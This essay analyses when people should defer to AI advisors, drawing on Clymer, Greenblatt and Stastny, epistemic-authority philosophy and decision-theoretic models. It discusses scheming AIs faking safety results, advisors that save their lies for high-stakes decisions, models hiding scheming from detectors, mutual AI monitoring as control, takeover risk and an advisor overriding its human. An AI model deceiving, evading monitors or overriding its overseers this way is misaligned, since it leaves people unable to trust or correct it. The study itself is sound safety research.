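Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in early 2025 that human oversight may add very little safety by the time anyone considers giving it up. He imagines a researcher whose AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day. She still has to press a button to approve each deployment, but in an eight-hour day she would have less than three seconds to review each task. If the agents were faking their safety results, she wouldn't know. In Clymer's terms, a developer has "passed the buck" to AI once AIs do most of its research and human oversight makes little difference to safety.

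Clymer compares a handover to AIs with keeping people involved, rather than trying to show that a handover is safe in absolute terms. People leak secrets, make mistakes and sometimes collude. On this view, a handover improves safety if the AIs are at least as capable as the people they replace and keep behaving as they did in testing. Clymer expects developers to find it fairly easy to show that the AIs are capable, but harder to show that they can be trusted.

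One of his arguments for trusting them applies even to a principal who remains unconvinced. Suppose a developer trains an AI to simulate the members of its own safety team. The simulated researchers do the equivalent of several years' work, including thousands of experiments, and conclude that the company should hand over to a particular AI. The real researchers then read samples of the logs, with other AIs pointing them to the most suspicious parts, to check that the simulated ones worked as honestly and as well as they would have. If they did, the real team would gain almost nothing by doing the research itself. The principal would be deferring to the conclusion she would have reached with more time, much as Arthur acts on Hugh's predicted judgement.

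Clymer also considers AIs that nobody trusts. Developers could make them monitor one another, so that none could misbehave unless many coordinated. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator, stayed in power for nearly a decade after most of the country came to hate him, because his opponents found it so hard to act together. Clymer accepts that such arrangements will fail once AIs become capable enough, and would use them mainly as a second line of defence.

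Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, asked how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could train an AI whose arguments deserve trust. He imagined the charitable funder Open Philanthropy in 2020 trying to train an AI to tell it whether its forecasts about AI were groundless. Whenever Open Philanthropy holds an essay contest to find its own mistakes, the judges give the prize to someone who says AI is even less dangerous than they thought, so an AI trained on their verdicts would learn to reassure them.

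Clymer replied that he would train an AI to imitate the way people improve their opinions when they have longer to think, rather than to repeat their present opinions. In his example, developers start with an AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky working for three months. Many copies of it together build and test a simulation of six months' work, which helps to build one of twelve months, and so on up to many decades. No AI has to do something very different from what its predecessor could test.

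Another critic thought that this couldn't work in general, because some problems need one long chain of thought that no number of short ones can replace. Clymer conceded that the scheme was inefficient and said he had meant it only as an illustration. He instead expected developers to train AIs mainly on tasks with checkable answers, add some training on harder ones, and hand over to the AIs if they seemed to change their minds in response to evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do. The critic asked why good performance on checkable tasks should carry over to questions that nobody can check.

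Clymer's reply improves on judging conclusions by whether they sound right. Developers can test a way of reasoning on questions whose answers they know, even if they can't check its answer to the question they care about. But the test supports a handover only if that way of reasoning still works on much harder questions, and Clymer gives no strong reason to expect that it will.

A different reader pointed out that an AI can fail without being dishonest. If a kind, well-behaved musician took charge of the economy and ruined it, nobody would conclude that the kindness had been fake. Clymer answered that developers have to establish competence separately, and that the AIs would be following instructions rather than solving new moral problems when the stakes were high. The reader doubted that an AI could make almost every decision about building its successor without facing such problems.

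### The dishonest advisor

Greenblatt and Stastny mostly assume that other work has dealt with scheming. They also set aside other problems that could make tests misleading, such as an AI behaving differently because it can tell it is being tested. These assumptions remove the main reason Wyeth and Demski give for caution, so the argument can't help an engineer who doubts that her advisor is honest.

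They acknowledge that the assumption matters. If AI development continues as it is now, they think somewhat more of the risk comes from AIs that lack wisdom or competence than from scheming. But for a developer that tries hard to be safe and has months of lead, they expect most of the remaining risk to come from scheming. Their figure of over 90% therefore leaves out the largest danger in the case where a handover would be most defensible. Part of their answer is to choose weaker AIs. They also defend treating scheming as a separate problem, since developers will learn much more from testing an AI's judgement once they know that it isn't trying to fool them.

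Clymer thinks most of the work left for people is preventing this kind of deception. Oliver Habryka, another critic, asked what a developer should do after catching a model scheming. Training the model to stop showing signs of scheming may only teach it to hide them. One reader suggested throwing the model away, training another by a different method, and using the detector only to choose between them. This is safer because neither model is trained against the detector, much as a teacher learns more from an exam if the pupils haven't practised on the same questions. Habryka replied that developers would still find it hard to tell whether they had removed the scheming or just the evidence of it. Clymer agreed that the work would require a good deal of paranoia.

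### The argument from haste

Greenblatt and Stastny say, without argument, that full deference is the best available strategy only for people who are in a great hurry and can't buy more time. They add that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and that more time would be much better. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarises a later plan by Greenblatt and a co-author for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. The company would stop making its AIs more capable once they reached roughly the minimum needed for a handover, spend most of its lead making them trustworthy, and then hand over to them. Greenblatt and the co-author admit that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover".

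The admission is compatible with the earlier estimate, because a 90% chance of success given a good start does not determine how likely a good start is. If the company had a 40% chance of a good start and would fail without one, its overall chance of success would be 36%.

An argument for deferring to an AI because time is short also depends on what else people could do. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes two alternatives that don't require trusting an AI's judgement on work people can't check. The first is for the company to stop, let its rivals overtake it, and offer them whatever it learns about safety. The roadmap calls it quite plausible that hindsight will show this to have been the obviously moral choice, but very unlikely that chief executives would accept it. The second is to build working copies of human brains in software, so that human minds could keep up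 with AI. With help from powerful AIs and perhaps trillions of dollars, this might take three to five years, far longer than the company has.

Greenblatt and his co-author think that if companies don't hand over to AIs deliberately, they will drift into it. They will keep making their AIs more capable until nobody can follow what the AIs are doing, without ever having decided to trust them. A deliberate handover to AIs that developers have tested looks much better than that, which is a reason to plan for one but not to hurry towards it.

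More time might not change who ends up making the decisions. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) describes a recommended scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by a decade, to 2040. One of its authors said in discussion that by the end, people should mostly be handing over to the AIs, which might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems. The author agreed with a critic that making AIs that good at philosophy may be very difficult and not happen by default. The hope is that many people working for years with AIs of roughly human ability would make progress on it.

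### Errors in the first handover

If each of ten successive handovers had an independent 95% chance of going well, and nobody could repair a bad one, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time. Clymer, like Greenblatt and Stastny, replies that errors needn't accumulate, because each generation of AIs would look for them. He compares the process to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push but not after a large one. He says he doesn't know whether the comparison holds, and adds that AIs could investigate the question as well as people could.

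The AIs would be looking for errors with the same judgement that may be at fault. An AI that gives too much weight to reassuring arguments will probably accept a reassuring argument that its successor is safe. Both proposals therefore rely on variety. Clymer would use a range of simulated researchers that are likely to make different mistakes and so notice one another's. Greenblatt and Stastny would test different ways of reasoning on similar problems, and let people fill in where the first AIs are weak, for as long as people can keep up. For failures that are easy to detect and do no serious harm, people and AIs could work side by side for a while and compare results.

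None of this helps much with a fault that all the AIs share because they had similar training. Greenblatt and Stastny expect that training may give AIs biases that people don't have, much as evolution may have given people a tendency to believe what suits them. They aren't sure what those biases would be. Developers could tell the AIs to be very cautious about handing over to a successor, and to do much more safety work first. Greenblatt and Stastny think this could make up for a fairly poor start, but not for scheming or sufficiently bad judgement.

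## The case for weighing both judgements

A principal could also treat the advisor's opinion and her own hunch as evidence, without giving either priority, and believe whatever the two support together. Philosophers have debated this for years, mostly with doctors and scientists in mind.

### Replacing reasons or adding to them

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that people who accept an authority let its decisions replace their own reasons. Tennis players who accept an umpire don't weigh her call against what they saw. Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022) describes how the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended this idea from action to belief. On her *preemption view*, an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where p is the claim being judged. On the rival *total evidence view*, the listener adds the authority's word, which may count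 for a great deal, to what she already knows.

Suppose the engineer thinks the change has a 30% chance of being safe and the advisor thinks it has a 95% chance. Under preemption, if she accepts the advisor as an authority, she should adopt its estimate of 95%. Under the total evidence view, her estimate might be 90% or 60%, depending on how strong her own reasons are.

Even under preemption, the principal decides whom to treat as an authority and can change her mind. If a doctor with an excellent record tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, Zagzebski thinks the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority, because the patient is surer that nobody should take 4,000 pills a day than that the doctor is competent. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, holds that people can test a belief only by whether it survives conscientious reflection on everything else in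 their minds. Critics replied that people can make their beliefs fit together in more than one way. For example, a father who can't accept that his son died in a war could reject all the evidence of the death. Zagzebski grants that it is sometimes unclear which belief to give up.

The engineer can likewise give up either her view of the change or her view of the advisor. A recommendation that merely feels wrong is much weaker evidence against an advisor than a recommendation of 4,000 pills.

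### The track-record argument

Raz's main argument for preemption is about accuracy. Suppose the advisor gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions about the network right, and the engineer gets 70. If they disagree on 30 of the questions, the advisor must be right in 25 of those cases and the engineer in 5. If she overrules the advisor in six of the 30, chosen more or less at random, she can expect to correct one mistake and introduce five. That leaves her with 86 right answers, instead of the 90 she would have had by always deferring.

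But people don't usually overrule experts at random. If the engineer knows something the advisor has missed in six disagreements, and she is right in four of them, overruling it only in those six gives her 92.

Defenders of preemption can answer that in those six cases the advisor was never her authority. Jäger reports a version of this reply by Constantin and Grundmann. An astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but someone looks for it on a clear night and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann accept that the observer should trust her eyes, but they say the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain, because the observer has a method of answering it that is at least as good. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose authority even if the observer did see the comet and the prediction was correct.

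Both sides would tell her to look at the sky, so much of this dispute is about the word "authority". For a principal, it matters whether she can recognise the six cases in advance. Kahneman's verdicts on officer candidates felt equally strong to him whether they were right or wrong. If her objections are like that, she is in effect overruling the advisor at random, and the track-record argument applies to her.

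### What the advisor already knows

As a trainee pilot, the philosopher Józef Bocheński had to plan a long flight. After careful calculation, he decided to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and took off without giving a reason. Bocheński followed. Jäger tells the story because the instructor probably hadn't considered Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good.

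When a person has a reason that the advisor lacks, combining it with the advisor's judgement should help. Katherine Dormandy uses probabilities to argue that an authority's word and an independent reason together support a claim better than the authority's word alone. If the advisor's word makes a claim 90% likely, an independent clue that is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false raises that to nearly 95%.

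If the advisor has already taken the clue into account, though, the principal would be counting it twice. Jäger doubts that this objection works, because the fact that an expert believes something partly because of a clue is a different reason from the clue itself. That is true, but different reasons can carry the same information. If someone reads a thermometer and a colleague then reports the same reading from it, she learns mainly that she didn't misread the dial, and very little more about the temperature.

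The engineer should therefore ask whether the advisor has the information she has. Suppose she knows that a contractor is about to connect an old machine that appears in none of the logs. She can tell the advisor and ask again, which is usually better than trying to work out how much the machine matters. But if she can't say what caused her unease, she can't share the cause or tell whether the advisor has already considered it. She could still report that an experienced engineer feels uneasy. A good advisor would take that into account, but it would need a record of how often her unease has been justified.

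Doubt about the advisor is another reason for a person to give her own opinion some weight. If she isn't certain that the advisor is the better judge, she can average the two opinions, giving the advisor's a weight equal to her confidence that it is. Full preemption, where the advisor's opinion replaces hers entirely, would then require certainty, which she should hardly ever have. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) discusses what duty people would still have to believe experts if philosophers gave up on preemption. Under this averaging rule, the duty would often be strong. If she is 95% sure that the advisor knows better, her own opinion gets a weight of only 5%.

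### Total evidence applied to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange argues that some AI systems could qualify as authorities, although few yet do, and that preemption, or replacing one's own reasons with the authority's judgement, is riskier with them than with people. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered whatever they know. Human experts hesitate or contradict themselves, which gives listeners some warning, whereas an AI may sound confident whether it is right or wrong. A doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained diagnosis has no reasons left to examine. This last worry applies more to a system that classifies scans than to one that explains its answers at length, though the explanation may not be the real cause of the answer.

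Lange's own rule is that the user should defer to the system, with four exceptions. She should withhold or reconsider her deference if the question lies outside the system's tested domain, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or if she has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but in practice the system's judgement is the default, and the user's reasons matter mainly when they trigger an exception.

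He claims it has three advantages: it lets experts keep their skills, offers a case for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values, and implies that users who distrust an unproven system are reasonable.

The argument about skill is only indirectly about truth. A doctor who stops making diagnoses will eventually be unable to notice when the AI is wrong, so her accuracy may suffer later. But that doesn't mean her opinion should affect today's diagnosis. She could stay in practice without reducing accuracy by writing down her own diagnosis, comparing it with the AI's, and following the AI every time. Lange's rule, however, requires her to make a diagnosis only if she suspects that an exception applies.

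The case for distrust concerns truth, and so does the case for oversight, because somebody has to notice when an exception applies. But defenders of preemption can accept nearly all of this, since they too would check that a system has a good record in the relevant domain before treating it as an authority. The two views clearly differ only over the exception for reasons that the system hasn't considered, and that exception helps only a user who can tell when she has such reasons.

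Jäger resists preemption for a different reason, which is that people want to understand things as well as be right about them. A good teacher wants her pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than drop their own reasons and copy her conclusions. This describes teaching well, but it fits the engineer's case less well because the engineer's customers care mainly about whether the network survives.

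Jäger and Lange are also willing to define an authority as someone who is both able and *prepared* to help. An advisor that is brilliant at networks but wants to deceive the engineer isn't an authority in this sense, so she has to determine whether it is honest before she can apply either view.

### When she would delegate every decision

The philosophical dispute has a mathematical counterpart, in which a person defers to an advisor if she prefers to let it make her decisions. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) worked out what she must think of the advisor before she would let it make all of them. They assume that the advisor will choose by her values and that the two differ only in their beliefs.

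Take any quantity X that the principal is unsure about, such as the money that a change will save. Write A(X) for the advisor's estimate of X, which she may not know, and H(X) for hers. She *totally trusts* the advisor if, for every quantity X and every number t,

H(X | A(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Total trust means that if a person learned only that her advisor's estimate was at least t, her own estimate would be at least t as well. Dorst and colleagues proved that she is willing to delegate every decision to the advisor if and only if she totally trusts it.

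An example shows why she needs total trust. Suppose that when she learns the advisor values some change at $100 or more, she values it at only $90. Suppose also that the choice is between the change and a sum of cash just under $100, close enough that the advisor's estimate never falls between the two amounts. The advisor will choose the change whenever it values the change at $100 or more. In those cases she expects the change to be worth $90, less than the cash, so she would rather take the cash herself.

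Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give a small example. There are two possible states of the world, a and b, and the principal thinks them equally likely. She has to bet on one of them, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong, so either bet is worth 0 to her. If the true state is a, the advisor gives a a probability of 0.8. It then values a bet on a at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and a bet on b at −0.6, so it bets on a and wins. If the true state is b, it gives b a probability of 0.9, values a bet on b at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and wins again. Delegating is therefore worth

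0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

which is better than 0. She doesn't need to know what the advisor thinks. It is enough that in both states it is closer to the truth than she is.

Dorst and colleagues describe the opposite case, an "anti-expert" that gives the true state a probability of 0.2, whichever state that is. It always backs the wrong state, so delegating to it is worth −1.

The best-known older principle required a person to copy her advisor's probabilities exactly. Total trust requires less, and she can have it even when the advisor isn't sure that it is the one worth listening to. The older principle fails in that case, because once she supposes that the advisor is the one worth listening to, she is certain of something it doubts and so can't be copying all its opinions.

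But total trust asks for more than a good record on yes-or-no questions. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possible states in which, for every yes-or-no question, learning that the advisor is at least so confident of something would make the principal at least that confident too. She still shouldn't delegate everything. One gamble pays 29 in the first state and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. She gives the states probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so to her it is worth

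0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26

The gamble is worth at least 0.3 under each of the three sets of opinions the advisor might hold, so the advisor would certainly accept it. A developer who tests a model on thousands of questions with right and wrong answers could miss this kind of disagreement, because it appears only when somebody has to combine several probabilities with the stakes.

Dorst and colleagues also proved that a person totally trusts an advisor exactly when she expects its estimates to be at least as accurate as her own, on every reasonable measure of accuracy. This supports the track-record argument less than it seems to, because the comparison is with the estimates she had before she heard from the advisor. She may do even better by hearing its opinion and then deciding for herself.

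Another example from Herrmann and colleagues illustrates this. The principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. A forecaster will give either a 60% or a 40% chance, and she believes it is extremely underconfident, so that it always rains after a 60% forecast and never after a 40% one. She will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. If the price is 50 cents, buying the ticket unaided is worth nothing to her on average. She expects the forecaster to buy it only when rain is coming, so delegating is worth 25 cents on average. Whatever the price, she expects to do at least as well by delegating as by deciding unaided. But if the price is 90 cents, the forecaster never buys. If she hears a 60% forecast and decides for herself, she buys the ticket and expects to make 10 cents. In the published version of the paper, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026)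 describe this as a disagreement about facts, since the principal and the forecaster have the same values.

The best argument for weighing both judgements is that even a person who would rather delegate to the AI than decide alone can gain by hearing its advice before deciding, provided that she knows something about the AI's habits and has time to use that knowledge. People may not do this well in practice, and an engineer under attack may not have the time.

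The theorem is also about the advisor's beliefs, but the engineer knows only what the advisor tells her. If it chooses its messages to steer her, she could totally trust its beliefs and still have good reason to distrust its advice.

### When the advisor wants something else

Herrmann and colleagues drop the earlier assumption that the advisor chooses by the principal's values, and ask when she would still let it make every decision. The advisor must share any preference between options that she would have after learning exactly what it believes and wants. It must also roughly agree with her about which events are more likely than others.

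Even slight misalignment is enough to break this condition. Suppose the advisor shares all the engineer's goals but slightly favours equipment from the company that built the advisor. Then she and the advisor would choose differently between some pair of options, and if she has delegated every decision, that choice is the advisor's. Its good decisions elsewhere don't make up for this, because the condition has to hold for each decision separately.

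The proof needs a rich set of possible options, and it assumes that both parties maximise expected utility and that the advisor is certain of its own beliefs and values. Real AI systems are often less consistent than this. Herrmann and colleagues expect that to make delegating everything harder to justify, since if it is hard to justify with an advisor that everyone understands, it should be harder with an opaque one.

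The result doesn't refute Greenblatt and Stastny. "Every decision" includes decisions nobody will ever face, and a handover can be worthwhile if it goes better on average over the decisions that do come up. But the wider the AIs' mandate, the more likely it is to include a decision where their values and people's favour different choices.

### Delegating one kind of decision

Herrmann and colleagues propose a test for limited mandates that real advisors could pass. The principal estimates the total harm, by her own values, that she should expect from her mistakes across the decisions likely to arise, and does the same for the advisor's mistakes. She delegates if the advisor's total is lower.

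Suppose the engineer mishandles 12 of every 100 routine alerts. The advisor mishandles 3, and for 4 others it orders an unnecessary upgrade that profits the advisor's maker. If all these mistakes do about the same harm, she should delegate the alerts, even though she knows the advisor will sometimes put its maker's profit ahead of her interests. She shouldn't delegate them if one of the upgrades would expose every customer's records.

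The advisor may also have *reach*, meaning access to options that the principal doesn't have. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens any box that doesn't lose money on average. Alice has access to three boxes, each with three equally likely payoffs:

- −6, 3 or 9, which averages 2
- −8, −4 or 12, which averages 0
- −10, 2 or 3, which averages about −1.67, so she leaves it shut

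If she is equally likely to face each of them, she makes about 0.67 per box. Bob has access to the same three and to two better ones, which average 2.5 and 5, so he makes 1.90 per box. He could keep 1 per box as a fee, which Alice would rather not pay, and she would still do better by letting him choose. (Herrmann and colleagues compare the two with a score that also counts missed winnings as losses, and it favours Bob by a similar margin.)

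The wider range of actions open to an AI can also make delegation worse. An AI may be able to manipulate others in ways people can't, or may enter high-stakes automated negotiations that a person would never have entered. An advisor that can reconfigure a whole network can do much more good or harm to it than one that controls a single machine.

A principal can find out whether delegating gives better results by trying it. Herrmann and colleagues treat this as a problem of learning which of two slot machines pays better, and in their preliminary simulations a standard learning method settled on the better choice. They recommend it only where mistakes do little harm and the same kind of decision keeps coming up. It also works only if the advisor's conduct on small decisions predicts its conduct on large ones. A scheming advisor would behave well on routine alerts and betray the principal only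 when it had enough to gain.

All this counts against having one default for every conflict. If the principal always follows the advisor, she relies on an agreement in values that she has little reason to expect. If she always follows her own judgement, she loses the advisor's help with the alerts it handles better, even allowing for those on which it cheats her. Most ordinary deference is limited to particular questions. Dorst and colleagues observe that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. The mathematics of this limited deference is incomplete. Dorst and colleagues proved that anyone willing to delegate every decision that depends on a particular question must totally trust the advisor about that question, but the converse was still a conjecture in their paper.

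A principal who sets defaults for each kind of decision has to define those kinds. If the engineer classifies the advisor's proposal as a network configuration, the advisor has an excellent record on thousands of similar cases. But she could also classify it as opening a route between two separated parts of the network during an attack, where the advisor may have no record at all. She can apply Herrmann and colleagues' test under either description, and may well get opposite answers.

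## How reliable each side must be

If the engineer knows which kind of decision she faces, and she and her advisor both have a record on decisions of that kind, she can work out which of them is more likely to be right. For a single yes-or-no question, she needs only a few numbers.

### One disagreement

The engineer and the advisor each judge whether a configuration change is safe, and half of all such changes are safe. The engineer's *accuracy*, meaning how often her sincere judgement is correct, is 70%. The advisor's is 90%. Each is as accurate about safe changes as about unsafe ones, and their mistakes are independent, so the advisor is no more likely to be wrong when the engineer is wrong. We assume for now that the advisor always reports what it believes.

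The advisor recommends the change and she thinks it is unsafe, so exactly one of them is right. The chance that the advisor is right and she is wrong is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. The chance that she is right and the advisor is wrong is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. The odds favour the advisor by

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 3.9 to 1

Her objection still lowers the chance that the advisor is right from 90% to 79%, whereas her agreement would have raised it to 95%.

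If both mistakes would be equally bad, she should follow the advice. If wrongly following it would be more than 3.9 times as bad as wrongly refusing, she should refuse, even though she is probably mistaken. The result also depends on how common safe changes are. If only one in ten changes were safe, the odds would be about 2.3 to 1 that she was right.

### An advisor that might lie

Total trust concerned the advisor's beliefs, but the engineer hears only its reports. Let a be the alignment probability, and suppose that a dishonest advisor always reports the opposite of what it believes. Such an advisor is right only when its own belief is wrong, which is 10% of the time. The advisor's *reliability*, meaning how often the advice as given is right, is therefore

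0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

With equal costs, the advisor should prevail only if this exceeds the engineer's own 70%, which requires a to be above 0.75.

If the advisor has a 95% chance of being honest (a = 0.95), its reliability is 86%, and the odds that it is right when they disagree fall from 3.9 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1. She should then follow her intuition whenever wrongly following the advisor would do more than about 2.6 times as much harm as wrongly refusing. The disagreement is also mild evidence of dishonesty. An honest advisor would contradict her 34% of the time and a dishonest one 66%, so a contradiction raises the chance that it is dishonest from 5% to about 9%.

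Making the advisor more capable does little to remove this doubt. A perfectly accurate advisor would still need an alignment probability, a, above 0.70, compared with 0.75 for one that is right 90% of the time. At a = 0.95, the odds in its favour could not exceed about 8 to 1, however much it knew. The more capable the advisor, the more the answer depends on a, which is hard to estimate for anyone who can't check the advice.

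### Shared mistakes and well-timed lies

The two sets of mistakes probably aren't independent. The advisor may have learned from the work of engineers like her, and picked up some of their errors. If c is the chance that both are wrong about the same question, the odds in a disagreement are

(0.3 − c) / (0.1 − c)

If their errors are independent, c is 0.03 and the odds are 3.9 to 1, as above. If c is 0.05, the odds rise to 5 to 1. If c is 0.10, she is wrong every time the advisor is, so whenever they disagree, she is the one who is wrong.

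Shared mistakes therefore strengthen the case for following the advisor when it and the person disagree. They also make agreement less reassuring. As c goes from 0.03 to 0.10, the chance that both are wrong when they agree rises from under 5% to over 12%. A default rule can't reduce this risk, because it applies only when they disagree.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) is about when a person can be sure of improving her numerical estimates by mixing in some of the AI's, without knowing exactly how the two are related. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, the AI has to be more accurate, and the person less accurate, in direct proportion to the correlation between their errors. Otherwise she may only be adding more of her own error.

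A dishonest advisor causes more trouble if it can choose when to lie. Suppose it certainly is dishonest but lies about only one question in twenty. Over a long record it is right

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

of the time. That is the same 86% as before, and an engineer could easily take it for an honest advisor having a slightly bad year. But if it saves its lies for the decisions that matter most, its reliability on those is 10%.

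If an advisor always lied, anyone who knew it was dishonest could do the opposite of what it recommended and be right 90% of the time. A cleverer dishonest advisor would mix in enough truth to make its advice worthless. The formula 0.1 + 0.8a assumes the first kind of dishonest advisor, which is not always the worst kind.

### Preparing for the worst advisor

Dworczak and Smolin make no assumption about how a dishonest advisor behaves. In their model, the principal doesn't know which of several states the world is in. She has some information of her own, and the advisor has different information, which leads it to assign a probability to each state. She chooses a rule for responding to its reports of these probabilities, and scores each rule by

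a × (expected result with an honest advisor) + (1 − a) × (expected result with the most damaging reports)

The best rule always amounts to a trust region, as in the earlier example of the engineer who treats a report of 95% as 60%. When a report falls outside the region, she acts on the belief at the region's edge that would lead her to the best action if the report were true.

One of their formulas shows why she should discount extreme reports. Suppose the engineer has to put a number on the chance that a change is safe, and her loss is the square of her error. She starts at 50% and has no information of her own. An honest advisor's estimates would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Her trust region then extends on either side of 50% by

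(1 − √(1 + a − 2a²)) / 2a

| Alignment probability | Reports she accepts in full |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | none that would move her from 50% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 95% | 17% to 83% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Even when she is 95% sure that the advisor is honest, she should treat a report that the change is 99% likely to be safe as 83%. A dishonest advisor sends a very high number whenever it thinks the change is probably unsafe, because that does the most damage. This happens half the time, whereas an honest advisor reports more than 83% only about 17% of the time. With a 5% chance that the advisor is dishonest, about 13% of reports above 83% are dishonest. The change is safe 91% of the time on average when such a report is honest and 25% of the time when it is dishonest, which gives a weighted average of 83%. Reports in the middle of the range come only from honest advisors, since a dishonest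 one has no reason to mislead her less than it could.

Dworczak and Smolin suggest that in radiology, a doctor could accept a model's moderate estimates of the chance of cancer. An estimate close to 0 or 100% would count as strong evidence, but the doctor would still need further tests or a second opinion to settle the matter. They want people to fix such rules in advance instead of deciding case by case how far to trust the model.

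Clipping works well when the principal can respond by degrees. If she can only approve or refuse, and has no information of her own, the best rule is nearly always to trust every report or none. Suppose that half of all proposed changes would gain the company 1 and the other half would lose it 3, and that the advisor knows which are which. Refusing everything gives 0. If she trusts the advisor, an honest one gets her an average of 0.5 per proposal, while a dishonest one recommends exactly the bad changes and costs her 1.5. Trust pays only if

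0.5a − 1.5(1 − a) > 0

which again requires a to be above 0.75. If the bad changes would lose 19 each, a would have to be above 0.95.

### How much alignment is enough

When there are only two possible states, an advisor can't guarantee the principal any benefit if a, the probability that it is aligned, is one half or less. A dishonest advisor can lie just often enough to make the reports as a whole no better than a coin toss. If a is 0.4, for instance, it needs to lie in five cases out of six, because then half of all reports are false. If a is above one half, most reports are true even if a dishonest advisor always lies.

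With more states the threshold can be much lower. Suppose an attacker controls one of ten servers, each equally likely, and the engineer has time to inspect only one. On her own she would find it 10% of the time. Her advisor knows which server it is but has only a 20% chance of being honest. If she inspects the server it names, she will succeed at least 20% of the time, because the worst a dishonest advisor can do is name a wrong one. An honest advisor always names the right server, while a dishonest one could name any of the other nine. With N states the threshold is between 1/N and one half, depending on what the advisor might come to believe.

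The theorem assumes that the advisor has a finite number of possible beliefs, and that its information and the principal's are independent once the true state is given. It also guarantees a benefit above the threshold only if every bit of information, however slight, is worth something to her. (In mathematical terms, her best expected payoff has to be a strictly convex function of her beliefs.)

The engineer's yes-or-no question fails this last condition, which is why it needed an alignment probability of 0.75 instead of one half. Suppose that, based on the advisor's report alone, the change has probability p of being safe. Her best chance of being right is the largest of 0.7, p and 1 − p. For any p between 0.3 and 0.7, she does best to follow her own judgement, as she would have without the report. If a is 0.6, for example, she has a 63% chance of being right when the advisor contradicts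 her and 76% when it agrees. She learns something from the advice but makes the same choice either way. If she could instead choose how many offices to switch to the new configuration, she could be more cautious when the advisor contradicts her, and an alignment probability just above one half would be enough for her to benefit.

Assuming the worst case may be too pessimistic. An advisor that slightly favours its maker's equipment is misaligned, but it isn't trying to do the principal as much harm as possible. If she prepares for the worst, she will throw away a good deal of its useful advice. The rule suits decisions where one successful deception would be a disaster, but it is harder to justify for routine alerts.

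### What to tell the advisor

Telling the advisor about something it has missed, such as the contractor's old machine, usually improves the advice, but only if the advisor is honest. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, the principal never does better by giving her private information to the advisor, since a dishonest advisor could use it against her.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study what to reveal to an AI that can't help without being told something. In their main example, doctors know that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. The doctors score 1 for each patient they treat correctly, −1 for each they treat needlessly, and 0 for each they leave alone. They tell the AI about a trait that 40% of patients have and ask how it relates to the need for treatment. If the patients with the trait are exactly those who need treatment, and the AI reports this, the doctors average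 0.4 per patient.

But a dishonest AI could report that none of the patients with the trait need treatment, and that two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the doctors' figures, so they can't detect the lie. The doctors then treat the 60% who don't need it and average −0.6. Checking an AI's claims against known totals limits what it can say, but here it doesn't rule out a lie that makes every treatment wrong.

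Fudenberg and Liang recommend giving the AI information that picks out small groups in which the need for treatment might be high, and making the same decision for everyone else. If 25% of patients need treatment and a trait separates 1% of all patients from the other 99%, the AI can cause needless treatment for at most 1%, because no lie consistent with the 25% rate could make treating the larger group look worthwhile. Sharing so little means the doctors gain less from an honest AI, so they should share more as their confidence in it grows. The engineer could similarly ask about a few suspicious machines before letting the advisor reclassify the whole network.

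### Why an advisor might defer

An advisor that wants what is best for the principal also has to decide whether to trust her judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that has an action in mind and isn't sure whether the human would want it. The AI can act at once and prevent her from interfering, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide.

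Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI asks and she always chooses correctly, she approves the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, which is worth 6. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, asking is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

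This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. An engineer who is right 70% of the time is reliable enough, since asking her is worth 3. If the human never makes mistakes, an AI that is at all unsure whether the action is good always does better by asking. It doesn't need to value obedience for its own sake, because her decision gives it information about what she wants.

The same argument favours the AI over the engineer when the AI is more confident. If it thinks the action is good with probability p, it gains by asking her only if her error rate e is below 1 − p, the chance it gives of being wrong itself. At p = 0.9, acting is worth 8 and asking her is worth 6. An honest advisor with these numbers would override her, just as she would have followed it, by her own calculation, when the losses were equal.

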